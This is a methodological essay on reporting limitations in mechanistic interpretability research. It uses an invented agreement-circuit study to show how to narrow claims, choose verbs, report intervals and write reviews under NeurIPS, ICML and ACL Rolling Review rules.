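Many researchers can't afford 156 participants, let alone 156 experts. A small study can still be worth running if they draw more modest conclusions from it. Only 11 of the 220 papers in Peters and Carman's review described their research as preliminary, exploratory or a pilot, although that description would have been accurate for many small studies.

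A pilot is useful for finding problems with the study itself. Eight participants are enough to show that the instructions are confusing, that the task takes 40 minutes instead of 15, or that everyone scores 95% without any explanation. The researchers can then fix these problems before spending most of the budget.

A few readers can also reveal faults in an explanation. If a phrase in the circuit's description misleads 30% of readers, the chance that it misleads at least one of eight is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Asking readers to think aloud helps show what went wrong. Even if all eight understand the phrase, it could still mislead as many as 31% of people.

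If the researchers want to report an effect, they should include its interval. Suppose they can recruit only 12 people per group, each person judges 20 prompts, and accuracy is ten points higher with the description. With the same correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 25 points. A large drop in accuracy is therefore unlikely and a large gain is possible, but the researchers can't tell whether the description helps at all. If they also publish the prompts, the instructions and every answer, another team can repeat the study and combine the results.

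## Writing the limitations into the paper

The two invented researchers now have much better evidence than they started with, but their paper still concludes that "language models" compute agreement with a sparse, human-understandable circuit. A limitations section at the end would leave that sentence unchanged. They need to compare each claim with its evidence and then decide what to revise.

### Going through the claims

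1. Copy every claim from the title, abstract and conclusion into a list, and split any sentence that makes several claims.
2. Beside each claim, write what the study sampled, which cutoffs it used and who judged the result.
3. Mark any gap between the claim and this evidence.
4. Close the gap with a further check, narrow the claim, or keep the claim and state the limit next to it.

The invented conclusion is one sentence, but it makes five claims:

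| Claim | Sample | Cutoff | Who judged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "language models" | Two models from one family | None | Formula | No model from another family |
| "compute" | 200 held-out prompts | None | Formula | Nobody tested what the components do |
| "agreement" | Eight templates | None | Formula | Only a 36% match when an adverb precedes the verb |
| "sparse" | Circuits with 2%, 5% and 10% of the connections | At least an 85% match on the tuning set | Formula | The 5% circuit's score depends on the type of ablation |
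| "human-understandable" | Labels for 100 features | 9 of 10 pairs correct | Two outside readers | Nobody tested the circuit itself |

The researchers could close the first gap by repeating the search in a model from another family. Otherwise, they should replace "language models" with the names of the two models they tested. They have to narrow the claim about "agreement" because the circuit has already failed with an adverb, and another check won't change that. To keep "human-understandable", they would need something like the study with 156 participants. Without it, they should remove the word and state that nobody has tested whether people understand the circuit.

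Stating a limit alongside a claim makes sense only if the claim is still likely to be true. For example, researchers can write that a circuit does better than random circuits of the same size, and add that they compared the circuits only under mean ablation.

Narrowing a claim doesn't always make it reliable. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), researchers analysed the same model and task in more than 7,000 defensible ways and turned each result into a short statement about the circuit. Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. Naming only the layers, and not the circuit's size, would not have helped much, since 47.9% of analyses pointed to early layers and 43.6% to late ones. Even with only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs disagreed, out of a possible maximum of about 50%. A researcher with results like these should report how the analyses split,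 or drop the claim.

### Choosing the verb

The word "compute" causes a different problem, because no larger sample would justify it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles, drawn partly from neuroscience, for getting from a result to a claim about a mechanism. They distinguish information that is present in a model from information it uses, a component's causal relevance from its role, and the roles of single components from how those roles fit together. They also ask what stays the same across conditions. They don't prescribe verbs, but their distinctions suggest some:

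| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the noun's number from a layer's activity | "The number can be read from this layer" | "The model uses this information" |
| Changing that information changes the verb | "The model's choice depends on this information" | "This layer computes agreement" |
| Interventions have the effects that one account of a component predicts and rival accounts don't | "This head copies the noun's number to the verb's position" | "This is how the model handles agreement" |
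| Interventions on several components show which rely on which | "The second head relies on the first" | "Models handle agreement this way" |
| The result recurs in other conditions | "The same arrangement appears in all nine training runs" | "Language models have this arrangement" |

Two experiments on zebra finches show why the middle rows differ. Suddenly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so researchers can't tell from its effect what the silenced region does. In language models, too, later components sometimes partly compensate when a researcher ablates an attention head.

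In the other experiment, researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain while mice prepared a movement during a delay. The preparatory activity there soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

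In the invented example, the researchers replaced all activity outside their circuit with its average and compared the circuit's answers with the full model's. This test supports saying that the circuit "reproduces" the model's answers. They never ablated the circuit inside the full model, so they can't even say that the model depends on it.

Hu and colleagues also stress that every inference depends on the measurement method, so a sentence reporting an ablation result should name the type of ablation. They treat the object of study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. A circuit search always returns a circuit, even if a pattern spread over many components would explain the behaviour better.

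Claims about features need the same care. When a language model has generated a feature's label, Joshi and colleagues distinguish the claim that the feature corresponds to a concept from the evidence, which is usually that the label predicts when the feature is active on new text. The results section can report that the label predicts the feature's activity.

### What an informative statement contains

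Once the claims fit the evidence as well as they can, some limits will remain. "Future work could study more models" is true of nearly every paper, so it tells readers nothing about this one. An informative limitation statement contains four things:

- the limit
- the claim it affects
- the likely direction and size of the error
- a test that would settle the matter

For the invented study, one such statement would be, "The circuit matched the model on only 36% of prompts with an adverb before the verb, so our overall score of 84.5% probably overstates how well it works on ordinary text. Testing the circuit on sentences from Wikipedia would show by how much."

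Authors often don't know the direction of an error. When they don't, they should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that the error is small or that it makes the result conservative.

Vague statements also make it hard to tell whether authors have disclosed a limit at all. Lin and Liu (2026) had two people independently rate whether 30 papers disclosed the assumptions behind their causal claims, and reported the results in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. The raters agreed on only 57% of the papers, partly because they differed on whether informal remarks about limitations counted. Lin and Liu want authors to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. The last request is the most useful here because it requires authors to connect the limit to a claim.

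### Statements from published papers

Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. They also report that their test had 80% power only if circuits did better on their own frequency band by at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test would therefore almost certainly have detected a ten-point difference but could easily have missed a one-point difference.

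The statement would be better if it also gave the observed difference. Circuits did have an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band, and it was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues discount it because it disappeared under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, adding a band's own connections under zero ablation raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points on any band, so a two-point advantage could not have appeared.

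Bayat Makou and colleagues are more thorough about the level of detail, where they cover all four parts of an informative statement. Their search doesn't distinguish between positions in the prompt, so if rare and common words used the same connection at different positions, the circuits would seem more interchangeable than they are. They say which way this error would go, report a separate check that found only slight differences between bands, and explain that only a search by position could replace it.

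They also explain why they repeated each search only three times. The 75 circuits for their main task took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten GPU-hours each. They recommend at least five repetitions for models with a billion parameters or more. Two more repetitions for their two largest models would have meant 20 more circuits, which would take about 200 GPU-hours at the same average, and probably more because larger models take longer to run. Readers can use these figures to judge whether the explanation is reasonable.

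Méloux and colleagues studied only three tasks and one family of search methods. They argue that other methods would show the same instability, with GIM as a possible exception. This is much more useful than only stating the restriction, because another team can check the argument. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a different search method and also found that the connections in their largest model varied considerably between searches, which gives the argument some support.

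Méloux and colleagues write that instability may look different in less rule-bound tasks, but they don't say whether they expect more or less of it. They are more specific about the Jaccard index, which they say may understate how stable the most important connections are.

A third example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time. Near the beginning, they report that the method gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They add that their examples are successes and a biased sample, and that each captures only a small part of what the model does. They call the examples existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some context, with no guarantee that it operates in others.

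This disclosure is rare, and it is valuable because a reader who saw only the successes might assume that the method usually works. But the figure of a quarter is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to quantify precisely, and they don't say alongside it how many prompts they tried or what counted as satisfying. If they had tried 40 prompts, the 95% interval would be 14% to 40%, and with 400 it would be 21% to 29%. They also judged the graphs themselves, and another team might have found the same graphs less satisfying.

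Their introduction also goes beyond existence proofs in one place, where they write that the model "routinely" uses several intermediate steps before answering. Selected examples can't support a claim about frequency. They handle frequency better in their study of rhyming poems, where they report finding features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined and explain that in the others either the method missed the features or the model did not plan.

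They also explain that a safety audit using the method would provide only modest evidence that a model was safe if it found no problem. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10% of models have a hidden problem, and an audit detects it in a quarter of those and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 7.7%. Someone deciding whether to release the model would learn more from that calculation than from the phrase "our method has limitations".

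### Where to put a limit

A limitation belongs in the abstract if leaving it out would mislead someone who reads only the abstract. Bayat Makou and colleagues say there, in one sentence, that they did not test for specialisation by position or within components. Lindsey and colleagues put their success rate before the case studies. Méloux and colleagues draw conclusions in their abstract about circuit discovery in general, but don't mention the three tasks or that they measured exact effects in only one small model. They could fix this with a few words, such as "in three standard tasks".

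Dinu and colleagues put their most precise limitation in a footnote, where they explain that they measured only whether novices could use a ranked list of features to tell which of two models was more accurate. In the limitations section, they write that their findings have questionable external validity because no universal measure of interpretability is well defined, which would apply to any study of this kind. In the abstract, they report that explanations were of marginal use "in our task". Naming the task there would have taken about ten more words and told readers much more than the limitations section does.

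A limitation that changes a paper's headline claim should appear next to that claim. Even researchers who study disclosure can get this wrong. Lin and Liu say in their abstract that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have known whether the papers contained such sections. Lin and Liu explain this in the body of the paper. The main evidence for their claim is therefore their earlier reading of ten papers, which they had not chosen at random and which one person rated.

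An abstract can't include every limitation. Authors can rank limitations by how much each would change the main claim, put the top one or two in the abstract, and leave the rest for later in the paper. Qualifying every sentence would make the most important limitations harder to find.

### Disclosure as an excuse

Someone could object that writing limitations into a paper encourages authors to exaggerate. They may feel free to overstate their results in the introduction because they can point to the stated limitations if a critic complains. Meanwhile, other papers will cite the overstated results.

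The objection is right about limits that contradict the claim. A simple test is to join the claim and the limit with "but". "The circuit reproduces the model's choices on simple sentences, but we don't know whether it works on longer ones" makes sense. "People can understand the circuit, but nobody outside our team has tried" doesn't, because the second half removes the evidence for the first. When the joined sentence sounds absurd, the authors have to change the claim.

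Authors should still disclose limitations. If the invented researchers left out the adverb result, their claim would be just as inflated, and readers would find it harder to notice. But disclosure should not count as support for a broader claim. A reviewer can reasonably ask for a different title even when the limitations section is excellent.

### The invented paper, rewritten

The original conclusion was that "language models" compute agreement with a sparse, human-understandable circuit. For the new version, the researchers use the score on the third set of prompts, because they found the circuit on the first set and chose its size on the second. With the same correction for templates as before, and a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval for that 84.5% is 69% to 93%. The rewritten conclusion, also invented, is:

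> In one language model with a billion parameters, a circuit with 5% of the connections reproduces the model's choice between singular and plural verbs on 84.5% of new prompts. These prompts come from four simple templates, and average activity replaces everything outside the circuit. The circuit fails when an adverb precedes the verb. Separately, two outside readers could use 70 of 100 feature labels to recognise text that activates the labelled feature.

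"Reproduces" replaces "compute", and stating the 5% figure lets readers judge whether the circuit is sparse. The result for the labels has its own sentence because the researchers drew the labelled features from the whole model. A matching title might be "A small circuit reproduces most verb choices on simple sentences in one language model".

The conclusion names the type of ablation because the result depends heavily on it. The researchers should also report in the results section that 84.5% missed the 85% threshold they had set in advance.

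Their limitation statement could then read:

> We tested sentences from eight templates in one model and repeated the search in one smaller model of the same family. The 84.5% match (95% interval 69% to 93%, assuming a correlation of 0.1 within templates) probably overstates how well the circuit works on ordinary text, because the match fell to 36% when an adverb preceded the verb. The match also depends on the ablation method. On our first 200 prompts, it was 90% with average ablation, 78% with activity from another prompt, and 61% with zero ablation. The choice of connections is unstable (mean Jaccard index 0.45 over 100 bootstrap samples), so we draw no conclusions about individual connections. We have no evidence that people can understand the circuit. Testing sentences from Wikipedia would show how far the match falls on ordinary text, and asking people to predict the model's verb with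 and without our description would test their understanding.

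## How reviewers assess these limits

Before a conference accepts a paper, anonymous reviewers score it and comment on it, the authors reply, and an area chair, who oversees the reviewers, recommends a decision. All of them have to judge how much a limit matters, and large conferences publish rules for doing so.

### What the conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires a completed checklist with every paper. The first question is whether the main claims match the results, including "how much the results can be expected to generalize". The second is about limitations, and NeurIPS encourages a separate section on them but doesn't require one. Authors should state their strong assumptions, what happens if these fail, and whether they tested on only a few datasets or did only a few runs.

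Another question covers error bars. Authors have to state which source of variation the bars capture and how they calculated them, so readers can tell an interval across prompts from one across training runs. NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as an accuracy above 100%.

Authors can answer "no" to the NeurIPS checklist question about error bars if they give a reason. NeurIPS gives the example that error bars would take too much computation. That could excuse a team from repeating a circuit search 100 times in a large model, but not from reporting a Wilson interval, which takes one line of code.

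ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for computational linguistics conferences, is stricter. Under its 2026 call for papers, every paper needs a section titled "Limitations", and the organisers reject papers that lack one without reviewing them. The section was optional until the December 2023 cycle. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, but it can't introduce new results, so the scores in the two invented researchers' limitation statement would have to appear in the results section first.

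ACL Rolling Review's checklist, last updated for October 2024, asks authors to make clear whether a number comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs. ACL Rolling Review acknowledges that authors may fear reviewers will use admitted limitations as grounds for rejection, but says the outcome could be worse if reviewers discovered the limitations themselves. It promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty. NeurIPS makes the same promise in the same words, because the ACL checklist is largely based on an earlier NeurIPS one.

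### What the conferences tell reviewers

The review form for ICML (2026), a large machine-learning conference, has a field for limitations. Reviewers enter "yes" if the authors have discussed them adequately, and otherwise suggest improvements. NeurIPS has a similar field, and both conferences tell reviewers that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations.

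ACL Rolling Review's reviewer guidelines, as of April 2026, give the most detailed advice. Reviewers should not copy the authors' stated limitations into their list of weaknesses. If they think an acknowledged limitation invalidates the work, they have to argue for that. Anyone can think of another experiment, but a paper needs only enough evidence for its own claims, so reviewers should put requests for anything more under suggestions. Authors can report reviews that ignore this advice, and the area chair takes the reports into account.

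The same guidelines list common faults in papers, and several of them correspond to the limits discussed here:

- a sample that doesn't represent the population in the claim, such as models of one size standing in for all language models
- models or benchmarks chosen without a reason connected to the claim
- missing error bars or significance tests
- automated judges that nobody has validated for the task

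The list includes choices that authors justify only by citing earlier papers, which reviewers may challenge if they think the precedent was unsound. "Previous work also kept 5% of the connections" is therefore a weak defence of a threshold, although the list doesn't mention unexplained thresholds.

A sensible reading of an instruction not to penalise honesty is that reviewers should judge a limit no more harshly when authors disclose it than when a reviewer finds it. A disclosed limit can still count against a paper, since some limits defeat a claim even when the authors admit them. Reviewers may reasonably judge an undisclosed limit more harshly, because the omission would have misled readers and gives reviewers a reason to check the rest of the paper more closely.

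The rules also leave reviewers to decide how much each limit should count. On NeurIPS's six-point scale, 4 is a borderline accept and 3 a borderline reject, and both descriptions give "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject. Two reviewers can therefore agree about a paper's limits, yet one can recommend accepting it and the other rejecting it. NeurIPS tells area chairs to focus on the comments more than the scores, which helps only if the comments explain how much each limit matters.

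### A procedure for reviewers

1. Find the claim that the limit affects, and copy it in the authors' own words.
2. Decide whether the limit defeats the claim, whether the authors can fix it in a revision, or whether they only need to disclose it.
3. Ask for the cheapest check that could change your verdict.
4. Say what result would satisfy you.

The first step removes many objections. If the invented study had named its model instead of writing "language models", the use of a single model would not affect any of its claims, and a reviewer would only suggest testing a second.

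For the second step, it helps to judge the claim separately from the paper. Without outside judges, the invented study can't support the term "human-understandable", but its result about the circuit still holds. A limit undermines the whole paper only if nothing worth publishing remains after the authors narrow the claim. The authors can add the missing test on new prompts, and they need only a sentence to state the restriction to English. NeurIPS asks area chairs to make a similar judgement before the authors reply, separating papers whose problems are too large for the discussion period from those that could be accepted if the authors answer a few key questions. Area chairs should also tell authors which requests for experiments to ignore.

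The third step depends on what the authors already have. Reporting confidence intervals and scores for each template takes almost no extra work, because the data exist. Running a finished circuit on new prompts also takes little work. Repeating the search takes more, and testing a new model family or running a study with participants takes more still.

Time also limits which experiments authors can add during review. ICML scheduled its 2026 discussion to start on 24 March and required reviewers to acknowledge the authors' reply by 3 April, which left at most ten days for new experiments. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about ten GPU-hours per circuit. At that rate, 100 bootstrap searches would take about five days on eight GPUs, and ten searches would take half a day. Authors probably couldn't run a study with 156 participants in ten days, but they could delete the word "human-understandable"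 immediately.

At NeurIPS, authors can report new results in their reply but can't upload a revised paper, and the recommendation still rests on the original submission. If only a substantially different paper could resolve a reviewer's concerns, the reviewer should therefore say so at the start instead of asking for experiments that won't change the decision.

A check is also pointless if reviewers would reach the same verdict whatever the result. For example, more prompts from the invented study's four templates would change little, but 50 prompts from a new template could reveal a failure.

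For the fourth step, ICML asks reviewers to explain how possible answers would change their evaluation, and NeurIPS strongly encourages them to state what would raise or lower their score. Reviewers who name a number should allow for chance. Suppose a reviewer wants the circuit to match the model on 80% of prompts from a new template, and the authors test 50 prompts. If the true rate is exactly 80%, the circuit has a 42% chance of scoring below 40. A pass mark of 35 would be fairer, because the same circuit would fail only 3% of the time, and an unrelated circuit, which would match the model about half the time, would still pass only about 0.3% of the time.

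### Fair and unfair objections

The objections and replies in this table are invented:

| Limit | Fair objection | Unfair objection | Reply to the unfair objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | "The title says 'language models', but the authors tested one. They should name it or test another family." | "The authors should repeat this on the best commercial model." | "We make a claim about one open model. We can't ablate components of a model whose internals we can't access." |
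| Threshold | "Why keep 5% of the connections? What happens at 2% and 10%?" | "Any cutoff is arbitrary, so the result means nothing." | "We plot every size from 1% to 20%, and our method beats the alternative at all of them." |
| Sample size | "The 200 prompts come from four templates, and the interval ignores this." | "Forty features are only 0.25% of the 16,000." | "We drew them at random, so precision depends on the 40. The interval is 60% to 86%, and we claim only that most features passed." |
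| Human judgement | "The authors call the circuit human-understandable, but only they have judged it." | "There is no user study." (The authors claim only that a component has a causal effect.) | "We claim that ablating this component changes the verb, and the ablation tests that directly." |

Most objections that are unfair to one paper would be fair if its authors had made different claims. For example, a reviewer can reasonably ask for a user study when authors say their method will help doctors, and reviewers usually encounter the wider dispute over user studies through claims like this. At NeurIPS, the type of paper can partly determine whether such a request is fair. Authors choose from five types, and for one of them, "Use-Inspired", NeurIPS tells reviewers to check that the use case is real and that the methods and measures suit it. Authors who submit an explanation method for hospitals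 as this type should expect a reviewer to ask whether any doctors have tried it.

Authors can answer some fair objections without an experiment. Replacing "language models" with the name of the model fully answers the first objection in the table. Authors who do have a relevant result should give the number in the reply itself. Neither NeurIPS nor ACL Rolling Review requires reviewers to read appendices, so a result that answers an obvious objection should go in the main paper, where reviewers will see it before raising the point.

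### What public reviews can show

NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, and NeurIPS also publishes the discussion with the authors. If a paper is rejected, its authors can choose to make the reviews public. ACL Rolling Review keeps its reviews private.

These public reviews show how an objection develops, but they don't reliably show how often reviewers hold declared limits against authors. Suppose 100 papers declare a serious limit, and reviewers hold it against 40 of them. The conference accepts 4 of those 40 and 20 of the other 60. Someone who reads only the accepted papers' reviews will find the limit held against 4 of 24, or 17%, although the true share is 40%. Adding the rejected papers whose authors chose to make them public might not correct this, because those authors may be the ones who thought their reviews were unfair.

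An experiment would give a better answer. The organisers could prepare each paper with and without its limitation statement, and randomly assign reviewers to a version. To detect a fall in recommendations to accept from 50% to 40%, with 80% power, they would need about 380 independent reviews of each version. They would also have to spread the reviews over many papers, because reviews of the same paper tend to agree. Hiding limitations from reviewers could lead to bad decisions about real submissions, so the organisers would need volunteers, and papers whose acceptance didn't depend on the experiment.

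Without such an experiment, the instruction to reward honesty shows what the organisers want, but not what reviewers do.

### How reliable reviewing is

In 2014, the organisers of NIPS (now NeurIPS) sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 57%. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, that figure would have been 75%, so the committees agreed more than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin. The experiment is old, and it measured only overall decisions, so it can't show whether the committees disagreed about limits or about other things, such as how interesting a paper was.

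Lin and Liu provide more relevant evidence. Their raters often disagreed about whether papers had disclosed their causal assumptions. But these raters weren't reviewing for a conference, and reviewers who read the whole paper might agree more often.

Published papers provide indirect evidence of how reviewers assess these limits. Peters and Carman found that most user studies give no reason for their sample size, and Pičulin and colleagues found that most lack a discussion of limitations. Peer review evidently doesn't stop all such papers, but it's unclear whether the reviewers missed these problems, raised them without success, or didn't think they mattered.

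Language models might help reviewers find limits. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS describes a planned experiment in which every reviewer may use a language model provided by the conference for some papers but none for others. This is a good design for measuring how the tool changes reviews, because it compares each reviewer's work with and without the tool. NeurIPS wrote the description before reviewing began, so it contains no results, and warned that details might change.

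Nobody has a full list of each paper's limits, so even a clear difference between the two sets of reviews would not establish that language models find real ones. Researchers could test this by inserting known faults into sound papers and counting how many the model finds. They should also count its false alarms. For example, a model might find three of four inserted faults but also raise 17 unfounded objections. A careful reviewer could benefit from sorting through all 20, but one who pasted them all into the review form would make the authors answer the 17 unfounded ones.

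### A review of the invented study

Suppose the two invented researchers submit the first version of their paper, with its conclusion about "language models" and a "human-understandable" circuit. The following invented review uses ICML's scales, which run from 1 to 4 for soundness and from 1 to 6 overall:

> The authors report a small circuit for subject-verb agreement in one language model, and judge most of a sample of the model's features interpretable. Agreement is a good choice of behaviour because the correct verb is rarely in doubt, but the conclusion goes well beyond the results. My main concern is that the authors tested the circuit on the same prompts they used to find it. (1) Please run the unchanged circuit on 50 prompts from each of at least three new templates, including one that puts a word between the noun and the verb. If it matches the model on 35 or more in every template,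 I will accept the word "agreement". If it fails on one, please state the exception in the conclusion. (2) Please explain the choice of 5%, and add results for 2% and 10%, for random circuits of the same size, and for a second type of ablation. If the circuit works only at one size or under one ablation, the conclusion should say so. (3) Please repeat the search on ten bootstrap samples and report the overlap. A low overlap will lower my score only if the paper makes claims about individual connections. (4) Only the authors judged whether the features are interpretable, and nobody tested the circuit on readers. Removing "human-understandable" would resolve this without a user study. (5) Please replace "language models" with the name of the model, or test another family. The paper does not adequately discuss its limitations, and should mention the four templates and the single model. I rate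 soundness 2 (fair) and the paper overall 3 (weak reject), and would raise both scores if the authors resolve points 1, 4 and 5.

Three of the five requests need some computation, but none needs a new model or any participants. The authors respond with the checks and the rewritten conclusion from the earlier sections. ICML asks reviewers to explain their final recommendation and whether the reply addressed their concerns, so the reviewer adds:

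> The new templates resolve my main concern. The circuit passes on three of them but fails when an adverb precedes the verb, and the authors now say so in the conclusion. They have also removed "human-understandable" and limited the claim to one model. They report that the score on new prompts just missed the threshold they had set in advance, which I don't hold against them. The circuits vary a lot between bootstrap samples, but the authors no longer draw conclusions about individual connections. Under zero ablation, the circuit matches the model on only 61% of prompts. The best random circuit also reached 61%, but the authors tested random circuits only under average ablation. Testing them under zero ablation would show whether the circuit still beats chance there. The answer would not change my recommendation, since the conclusion specifies average ablation. I rate soundness 3 (good) and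 the paper overall 4 (weak accept). The evidence covers simple sentences in one model, which limits how many people will use the result, but the authors no longer claim more than that.
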